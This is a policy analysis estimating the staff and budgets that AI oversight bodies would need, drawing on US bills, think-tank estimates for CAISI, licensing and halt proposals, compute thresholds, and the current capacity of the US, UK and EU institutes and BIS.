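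Neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 is known to have reached the stage at which CBO estimates a bill's cost. S. 5616 lapsed without a committee vote, and S. 2938 has no recorded action after its referral to committee. The two frameworks were never bills, so CBO had nothing to estimate. The $50 million in Romney's bill is therefore its sponsors' own figure, and the bill does not include their calculation.

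If a committee votes to advance S. 2938, the Congressional Budget Office would have to estimate how many testers the Energy Department needs and what their computers would cost. That would give the bill a public cost estimate, which its sponsors never provided.

### Leaving the sum to appropriators

Hawley and Blumenthal can reasonably defend leaving a sum out of S. 2938. An authorisation provides no money, so the bill loses no funding by omitting a figure. Nobody knows how many developers will be training systems above 10^26 operations in three years, and a figure that looked right in 2025 might soon be much too low. Appropriators can adjust the amount every year and weigh it against the department's other needs. The department already has laboratories and supercomputers, and part of the programme's purpose is to find out what permanent oversight would require. A large figure would also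 give the bill's opponents an easy target.

Senators have left AI funding to appropriators before, but with a target. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) encouraged the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency funding with other committees, and set a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. The Energy Department bill from the same year also specified an amount, $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Most of that was for developing AI, but it shows that senators can specify a budget for AI work at this department.

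S. 2938's 90-day deadline for opening the programme is the best argument against waiting to fund it. Congress passes spending laws once a year, often late, and the stopgap laws it uses in the meantime usually don't let agencies start new programmes. If the bill became law in February, the department might have to open the programme in May and wait until the following winter for its funding. Until then, it would have to take people and computers from other projects, within the limits Congress sets on moving funds.

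A bill without figures also depends heavily on the goodwill of whoever runs the department. President Trump has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. An Energy Secretary who agreed with him could give the programme six employees, test one model a year and send Congress a thin report. It would be difficult to prove that this broke the law, whereas a shortfall would be easy to show if the bill required 60 testers.

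The lack of special hiring rules in S. 2938 is probably a worse omission than the lack of a budget figure, which appropriators could correct within a year. Exemptions from civil-service rules normally come from the law that sets up an office, as they do in Romney's bill. Without them, the Energy Department might receive a generous budget for red teams and still be unable to offer the salaries that skilled attackers can get elsewhere. It could hire through contractors or the national laboratories, which have more freedom over pay, but the bill doesn't direct it to.

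## Proposals that give figures for staff or money

Few plans to license or halt advanced AI give a figure for staff or money, and the main ones give none. Romney's bill includes $50 million, but for an office that would not issue licences.

More detailed figures exist for related proposals: a US bill to regulate digital platforms, a British plan for a national AI laboratory, and several budgets for the American institute that tests AI models. Some of these figures come from listing an agency's tasks, estimating the people and equipment each would need, and adding up the cost. Others are based on what an existing organisation spends.

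### Sums in bills

The Digital Platform Commission Act, which Senator Michael Bennet introduced in May 2022, would create a federal commission to regulate companies such as Facebook and Twitter. Its budget would rise from $100 million in the first year to $500 million by the fifth, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*. This would fund the whole commission, so the figures don't show what regulating AI alone would cost, although Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) notes that the 2023 version deals with AI more explicitly.

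In *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), Sen. Michael Bennet's office defended the idea by citing the creation of the FDA, the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These precedents help explain why Congress might want an expert agency, but not why this one should cost $500 million instead of $200 million. A later summary from Bennet's office (2024) describes a commission with five commissioners that could train volunteers to help watch for violations. Those volunteers might notice a social network breaking the rules, but they could hardly assess a safety case.

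Two recent US legislative proposals would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. FedScoop reported in July that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the amount should be higher. Also in June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

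The draft also covers the governance of companies that develop the most advanced models, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so CAISI might have more to do under it. But a fivefold difference in funding between two texts with the same sponsor suggests that the amounts depend partly on what Congress would pass.

### An estimate built from tasks

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published a much more detailed estimate in 2026, concluding that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year.

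IFP took CAISI's tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a Commerce Department announcement, and grouped them into four kinds of work. To estimate the staff needed for each, it spoke to people at leading AI evaluation organisations and looked at staffing in similar bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied this by 1.8 to cover other running costs, which gave about $351,000 per person.

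In August 2026 IFP put the total staff at 184. Dividing the cost of each kind of work by $351,000 gives a rough number of staff for it, and the last row contains the remainder.

| Work | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
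| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and support | About $12.6 million | 36 |

These costs add up to about $64.7 million. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, which gives $71.1 million. It then adds 10% of that sum for contracts and 8% for computing. The result, $83.9 million, matches the published total.

IFP published its calculations, so readers can challenge them. The last row has 36 people, more than IFP's stated ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff would give. IFP also acknowledges that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. If 50 of the 184 people cost $700,000 each instead of $351,000, the total would rise to about $107 million.

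IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million, which would pay for basic evaluations and standards but not for many secondary tasks. The President's 2027 budget request is close to this, at $27 million, but the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would not cover it. IFP suggests the Commerce Department could supply some of the money from the research account of NIST, CAISI's parent body. IFP thinks borrowing staff from other agencies, as Romney's bill would do, could not sustain even the limited version.

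*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Besides testing models, CAISI+ would warn the President about AI emergencies and fund safety research. It would also need a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from foreign governments. IFP budgets only about $5.7 million a year for computing, so the two estimates differ partly because they assume different equipment.

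An estimate based on a list of tasks can still be far too low if the list is incomplete. IFP's list doesn't include deciding licence applications, hearing appeals, inspecting data centres or prosecuting violations, because CAISI does none of these. If ControlAI used the $84 million figure for its own regulator, it would budget mainly for testers and leave out most of the lawyers and inspectors.

Some tasks also have no clear staffing requirement. Finding hidden backdoors in AI models is still a research problem, and IFP says CAISI could employ many more people on it before extra staff stopped being useful. IFP chose a low number partly because people outside government can do much of this work. Another agency could reasonably choose a number several times higher.

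IFP's estimate also assumes that many evaluations will last for years before they need major updates, so that engineers can later move to other jobs. That seems optimistic, since tests of AI models often become too easy within a year or two. By August IFP was calling its figures a minimum, and it thought that managing a national response to AI systems that do AI research would probably take substantially more staff and money.

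### Estimates by analogy

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) proposed a British laboratory called Sentinel, using an AI company as the reference point. Sentinel would test advanced models, develop ways to control them and advise the government on regulation. TBI wanted it to become the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually of an international one.

TBI noted that the London-based AI company DeepMind spent about £1 billion a year, mostly on salaries and computing, before it merged with Google's other main AI team. TBI didn't estimate what Sentinel's tasks would cost or say that Sentinel should receive exactly this amount. But it argued that the government would do better to give the laboratory no funding than too little for it to matter globally.

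The comparison is more useful for salaries than for computing. Sentinel would compete with DeepMind for the same researchers, but it would mainly examine large models, whereas DeepMind trains them. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating advanced models needs only 128 to 512 chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1, its largest model in 2024. Sentinel would need more computing power than a body that only tested models, because TBI also wanted it to invent AI algorithms that people can understand and control.

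Comparisons with the same organisation can also produce very different budgets. IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of government spending to AI evaluation as Britain does. Simply matching the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute would take about a tenth of that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's current funding, which IFP puts at $15 million, so the institute's budget would be just under $90 million.

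The larger figure rests on the assumption that the need for AI testing grows with a government's total spending, but testing a given model costs about the same in either country. The smaller figure rests on the assumption that the two institutes have the same job. Both figures are based on Britain's budget, so they would also be wrong if Britain spends too little or too much.

The $90 million figure is close to IFP's $84 million, but the two are not independent, because IFP compared its staffing estimates with the British institute. Their closeness is therefore weaker confirmation, and both could be too low if the institute is short of staff.

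Budget comparisons also don't show how free an agency is to act. Transformer notes that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A larger budget would probably not have prevented either decision.

| Proposal | What the figure covers | Annual figure | How the authors reached it |
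|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet's bill | A commission for digital platforms | $100 million, rising to $500 million | No published calculation known |
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI | $20 million | No published calculation known |
| Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | CAISI | $100 million | No published calculation known |
| IFP, main estimate | CAISI with 184 staff | $84 million | From tasks, with staffing compared to similar bodies |
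| IFP, comparison with Britain | CAISI at Britain's share of government spending | $850 million | By analogy |
| Federation of American Scientists | CAISI+, excluding set-up costs | $67–155 million | From a list of functions, with other budgets for context |
| TBI | DeepMind, as a reference point for Sentinel | About £1 billion | By analogy |

### Frameworks from 2026 without a figure

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that federal examiners continuously check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks meet federal standards. The checks would cover five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They would apply to companies that train models with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

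ARI models the oversight team on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks but doesn't say how many examiners the team would need. It asks for "dedicated funding and hiring authority" without naming a sum. Private firms could later take over some of the checks, and AI companies would pay them through a fund that the regulator runs. These fees would pay only the private firms, whereas ControlAI's user fees would support the regulator itself. ARI acknowledges that no healthy market of such firms exists yet, so the fees would not help in the first phase, when the government does all the examinations.

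ARI expects the government to keep enough expertise but eventually lack the people to examine every company continuously. This is plausible, but ARI gives no headcount, so Congress can't tell how many companies the government could examine before it ran short of staff.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but only after CAISI has built up enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI asks Congress for "sufficient funding" and for hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises US chip factories. It is sensible to introduce duties only when an agency can carry them out, but the condition still needs a measure, such as a number of evaluators or completed tests. Without one, companies and officials could argue for years about whether CAISI is ready.

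CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The rule would protect companies from delays they did not cause, but it would give them little reason to support a larger budget for CAISI.

ARI and OpenAI both get the grade "source named" for staff because they would draw on existing agencies. ARI names a source of money only for the private firms, while OpenAI relies on Congress to appropriate a sum it does not state.

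The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the inspections this would require. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and let inspectors in. Data centres that train AI would also have to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

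The essay compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. It argues that AI chips would be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories, owned by larger companies. It also offers a guess that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. That figure is a cost to industry and doesn't cover the number of inspectors or their cost to the government.

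The comparison with medicines is reasonable for registration, since inspectors can check a chip factory's sales records much as they would a drug maker's. But drug inspectors don't have to verify what code a machine is running. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A seeks to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and that the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Until engineers have a working method, nobody knows whether a team would need a day or a month to check a data centre, so neither a list of tasks nor a comparison with drug inspectors can give a reliable headcount.

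## How much work the proposed rules would create

The plans set thresholds, and researchers have estimated how many models, chips and large data centres exist. Those numbers are enough to work out a plausible range for the staff a regulator would need. The staffing figures below are rough arithmetic, not estimates from the plans. Several of the inputs are guesses, and nobody can say exactly how long the checks would take until someone has tried them.

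### The thresholds in chips

Dividing a threshold by an H100's 16-bit speed, about 10^15 FLOP/s, gives the equivalent number of H100s. The last column shows how long that many H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit on training in MIRI's agreement.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: cluster must be in a monitored facility | Above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | About 5 years |
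| ControlAI: data centre needs a licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | About 290 days |
| Aguirre: cluster needs regular permission to run | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | About 29 days |
| S. 5616: owner must register the data centre | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | About 7 hours |

At the same speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level above which MIRI would require approval. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days because they assume the chips run at 50% of full speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast. Under their agreement, an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, so a developer using the faster format would cross that level in about a week.

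The number format affects the other thresholds too. If a regulator counted 8-bit operations, ControlAI's limit would be about 50 H100s instead of 100, and the limit in S. 5616 would be about 50,000. Newer chips also reach a threshold in smaller numbers. According to *AI Chip Sales* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. About seven TPUv7s would therefore reach MIRI's limit. Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations and MIRI uses 16-bit, but this makes little difference for most chips because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed.

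### Models above the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for ControlAI's training licence, and 22 more that might exceed it. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number must be higher now.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in both Senate bills. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch calls speculative. Eight others have no numerical estimate because their developers have disclosed too little. Epoch infers the compute behind some models from their test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator with the power to demand records would get more accurate figures, but an official with only public information could not tell, for dozens of models, whether they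 exceeded the threshold.

Epoch's list also leaves out modified versions of models it has already counted. ControlAI would require an application licence for those versions, so the regulator it proposes would receive far more applications than there are models on the list.

The number of large models will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. There were 33 in mid-2025, so the forecast implies an average of 20 to 78 new models a year.

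### Chips and data centres

In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, a number that should double roughly every nine months. These chips vary widely in speed, so their combined computing power is a better figure to compare with the thresholds. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch's data, puts sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would have passed 30 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Most of Epoch's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

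Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a regulator could learn about most of it by questioning these five companies. An unknown number of owners held the other 29%, which came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

The largest sites are also well documented. Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centres, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 GW in total. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The next four each have between about 770,000 and 1 million. Epoch finds such sites by reading building permits and looking in satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and electricity substations.

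That method works much less well for small sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing power in November 2026, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. It warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing. Even some large buildings are hard to assess from above, since a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Adding sites has also brought diminishing returns. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% with 86 sites. Another 13 sites raised it by about one percentage point, though they may have been small, and the world total was growing in the meantime.

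The five largest sites have between 800 and 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the threshold in S. 5616 corresponds to a site of roughly 100 MW, so Epoch's list is a reasonable starting point for that bill's register. ControlAI's threshold corresponds to about 0.1 MW, and MIRI's to less. Nobody appears to have published a count of sites that small.

Even national totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on what Chinese AI models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk is confident in this figure only to within an order of magnitude, because nobody outside China knows how many chips it has smuggled in or rents abroad. If the true figure were even 10% higher, the extra chips would fill 17,500 clusters of 16 chips.

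### Two formulas for staff

Two formulas cover most of the work. The first gives the number of people who review applications:

reviewers = applications per year × hours per application ÷ working hours per reviewer per year

The second gives the number of people who visit sites:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × inspector-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector per year

An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day, so two inspectors who spend three days at a data centre use six inspector-days. In the calculations below, everyone works 1,600 hours a year, not counting holidays, sick leave and training. Inspectors who travel spend 120 days a year in the field and the rest on preparation and reports. Inspectors who live near one site can spend 200 days a year there.

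The number of hours each application takes is the weakest input to the estimate of how many reviewers are needed. S. 5616 is a rough guide, since it would allow its office up to 90 days for a review. A review might take about 5,000 hours if ten people worked on it full-time for all 90 days, or about 500 if four people finished it in three weeks. A government could replace these guesses with measurements by running trial reviews of three or four models and recording everyone's hours.

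### Staff for a licensing regime

The licensing calculation uses ControlAI's thresholds and covers the whole world, as if one regulator handled all the licensing. In practice, several countries might review the same model, which would require more staff.

The number of data centres has to be estimated indirectly. If the world has about 30 million H100-equivalents and Epoch's list covers 45% of them, about 16 million are at sites not on the list. There would be 1,000 of these sites if they averaged 16,000 H100-equivalents each, or 10,000 if they averaged 1,600.

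| Work | Low case | Staff | High case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licences | 20 applications at 500 hours | 6 | 80 applications at 5,000 hours | 250 |
| Application licences | 5,000 applications at half an hour | 2 | 45,000 at half an hour and 5,000 at 40 hours | 139 |
| Data centre inspections | 1,000 sites, one visit a year, 4 inspector-days each | 33 | 10,000 sites, two visits a year, 10 inspector-days each | 1,667 |
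| Total | | About 40 | | About 2,060 |

In the low case, two inspectors spend two days at each site once a year. In the high case they spend three days there and one day travelling in each direction, twice a year. The numbers of application licences are guesses. ControlAI doesn't make clear how much work its automatic approval would leave to officials, so the high case assumes that they have to test one modified model in ten.

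The totals leave out managers, lawyers, investigators who look for unlicensed developers, and the staff of the emergency board. But they include inspections that are not in ControlAI's briefs. Without inspections, the range falls to between 8 and about 390 people.

The number of data centres affects the total most. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000, with nothing else changed, increases the low total from about 40 to about 340. Raising the hours per training licence from 500 to 5,000 increases it only to about 97, and quadrupling the number of training applications increases it to about 60. ControlAI's regulator would therefore need a count of data centres more urgently than a better forecast of how many models companies will train.

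The regulator could reduce the number of sites by raising the limit for a compute licence. A limit of 1,000 H100s would exempt many universities and small companies. But a developer could then perform 10^25 FLOP at an unlicensed site in about 290 days instead of almost eight years.

### Staff for a halt

MIRI's agreement needs more people mainly because inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously instead of visiting once or twice a year.

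The number of those facilities is partly a choice, because the technical body could demand more consolidation if there were too many to monitor. Thirty million H100-equivalents would fit into 500 facilities averaging 60,000 each, or 2,000 averaging 15,000.

The low case can be modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant. Cameras and other sensors would cover nights and the inspectors' days off. In the high case, one American and one Chinese inspector are present at all times, which takes about 11 people per facility with three eight-hour shifts a day. Scher and colleagues also mention US slaughterhouses, which may not operate without government inspectors present. Unlike data centres, which usually run around the clock, slaughterhouses can close for the night.

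Officials would also have to visit clusters that are too small for satellites to find. There would be 6,000 of these if they held 1% of the world's computing power and averaged 50 H100-equivalents each, or 50,000 if they held 5% and averaged 30. The calculation assumes the visits are spread over two years, roughly what Appendix D of the agreement allows for the smallest clusters. Article V gives countries only 120 days, and meeting that deadline would take about six times as many inspectors.

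| Work | Low case | Staff | High case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching declared facilities | 500 facilities, two inspectors on 200 days a year | 1,000 | 2,000 facilities, two inspectors at all times | 21,900 |
| Visiting small clusters | 6,000 clusters, 2 inspector-days each, over two years | 50 | 50,000 clusters, 6 inspector-days each, over two years | 1,250 |
| Approving training runs | 500 runs a year at 80 hours | 25 | 5,000 runs a year at 400 hours | 1,250 |
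| Interviewing researchers | 5,000 people a year at 10 hours | 31 | 70,000 people a year at 20 hours | 875 |
| Total | | About 1,100 | | About 25,300 |

The numbers of training runs are guesses and could be too low. MIRI's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and large searches for the best settings, so one project could involve several runs. But some runs would be too small to need approval, and the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance so that developers wouldn't have to reapply for each one.

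The numbers of interviews come from MIRI's estimates of how many technical staff work at the top AI companies and how many people attend the main conferences. The hours include preparation and a written report.

The table leaves out intelligence officers, police and support staff. It also leaves out inspectors at chip factories, but there would not be many of them, because few factories make the main processors and two or three companies make most of the memory used with them. Even watching 50 factories, packaging plants and assembly sites around the clock would add only about 550 inspectors.

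Keeping inspectors on site continuously makes the most difference. That change alone raises the low total from about 1,100 to about 5,600, while quadrupling the number of facilities raises it to about 4,100. Interviewing 70,000 researchers instead of 5,000, at 10 hours each, raises it to about 1,500. Reliable cameras and sensors could therefore reduce the number of inspectors needed by thousands, if both governments trusted them to monitor facilities at night.

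On these assumptions, a halt would need between 12 and 27 times as many people as licensing. This somewhat overstates the difference, because a licensing regulator would also need on-site inspectors if it wanted to be sure what each cluster was computing.

### Growth in the number and power of chips

These calculations cover one year, but the amount of hardware changes quickly. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, it would be almost seven times as large after two years. Epoch AI puts the average since 2022 higher, at about 3.3 times a year. The number of data centres should grow more slowly, because companies are also building bigger ones, and a bigger site does not necessarily need more inspectors. MIRI's agreement would let the Executive Council limit annual AI chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw, and this limit would also keep the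 inspectors' workload down.

FLOP/s may also become a less useful measure of what a cluster can do. Computing capacity grew 2.6 times while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, by Epoch's estimate. The capacity to run agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 can run about eight times as many agents as its older H200, but its advantage in 8-bit operations is much smaller. These figures are theoretical. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of what Epoch had calculated.

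This matters little for MIRI's limits on training. But if inspectors also had to monitor what finished models were doing, two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents could take very different amounts of work to inspect.

### Better algorithms and the 16-chip limit

Better algorithms would add to the work even if nobody made another chip. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress of a factor of three each year. At that rate, the technical body would have to cut its limits to a third of their level every year to keep the same control over what people can build.

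| Limit | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100-equivalents | 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Training that needs approval, in FLOP | 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Forbidden training, in FLOP | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

After two years, the agreement would cover anyone with two H100s. The largest unmonitored cluster would cost about $56,000 at 2025 prices instead of $500,000, so many more people could afford one. If the technical body left the limit at 16 H100s, a hidden cluster could, on MIRI's assumptions, produce a model as capable as today's 10^24 FLOP models in about 80 days, instead of the two years it would take now.

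Nobody has counted small clusters, so it is unclear how many more a lower limit would cover. If the number of covered clusters rose in proportion as the limit fell, it would be nine times as high after two years. Inspectors would then have to search for 54,000 to 450,000 clusters, which would take 450 to 11,250 inspectors. Each cluster would also be harder to find. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly impractical to enforce, although they suggest eight might prove necessary.

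The extra work could arrive suddenly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. Owners of thousands of clusters might then need to report them within that month to an office that had not added any staff.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like it would let about two chips do what 16 chips, the proposed limit, could do before. They also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need far less computing power from the start.

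The agreement restricts research as well as chips because Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research were unrestricted. They doubt that governments could monitor all those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The restrictions would also save staff if researchers obeyed them. In the calculations above, interviewing researchers takes between 31 and 875 people, while two years of unrestricted progress would add between 400 and 10,000 people to the search for small clusters alone. But interviews can only partly establish whether researchers are obeying the ban.

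ControlAI's licensing scheme has no general ban on research into better algorithms, so its regulator would have fewer defences against this problem. To keep up with two years of progress, it would have to lower the threshold for a training licence from 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24. Reviewers might not find this too difficult. MIRI counts 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and Epoch counts 33 above 10^25, so applications might rise to between one and a half and three times their previous number. The data centre threshold would have to fall in the same proportion as the training threshold, from 100 H100s to about 11, and the regulator would then be looking for clusters smaller than those MIRI already expects to be hard to find.

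## Staff, budgets and expertise that governments have now

Four bodies employ most of the officials who could start this work soon: CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain, the European Union's AI Office, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). CAISI and the British institute test AI models but cannot stop anyone from releasing one. The AI Office can investigate and fine developers, but they don't need its permission to train a model. BIS issues licences, but only for exports, including exports of AI chips.

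| Body | Powers over companies | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Less than a third of the British institute's (July 2026) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan (2026) |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | None directly | More than three times CAISI's (July 2026) | Roughly $80–90 million, inferred from comparisons with CAISI (2026) |
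| AI Office (EU) | Can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines | About 145, of whom about 36 evaluate models (July–August 2026) | No separate figure known |
| BIS (US) | Can refuse export licences, investigate and impose fines | 585 funded positions (fiscal 2024), with 299 in enforcement by July 2026 | $235 million (fiscal 2026) |

### The American and British testing institutes

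CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The 8 November article puts its budget at $10 million a year. Transformer's July estimate was about $15 million because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the $351,000 a person that IFP assumed, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on chips or contractors.

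Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and also evaluates foreign models. But nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the results.

In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have run tests only days before, and its director was reportedly briefed on the technical side. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president.

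CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall took over and resigned within three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could suppress or change findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the connection could bring CAISI more money.

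Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, and presumably spends some of it on computing power. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The difference in size could explain this, although CAISI may have found problems that the companies didn't publish.

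The British institute also has closer ties to decision-makers, through which its advice reaches regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

Both institutes will need more staff time for each model as companies release more agents. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even for simple jobs such as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made earlier, so someone has to examine every step.

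### The EU AI Office since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also interview a company's employees and bar the company from the EU market (Associated Press, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

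Counts of the people doing this work differ. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article from Dagens PS, cites a Commission official who put the whole office at about 145 people and a researcher who estimated that only about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models. The article adds that this supervision will probably take more than 150 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published on 28 July, gives a count of 36. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

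If all 38 were new and joined the same team, it would roughly double to 74 people. But Dagens PS still reported the lower number after 2 August. The recruits may not have started yet, or the 38 may be mostly people Stan had already counted. Either way, the team, which doesn't inspect data centres, is probably about as big as the low licensing case requires and far smaller than the high case requires.

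The rest of the office has other duties, including supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Within a month, officials used the new powers to send developers formal requests for information. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

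There seems to be no independent assessment yet of how well the office has enforced its rules since August. The outside judgements date from around the time its powers took effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which called on the Commission to use those powers actively and early, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That period ends between November 2026 and February 2027.

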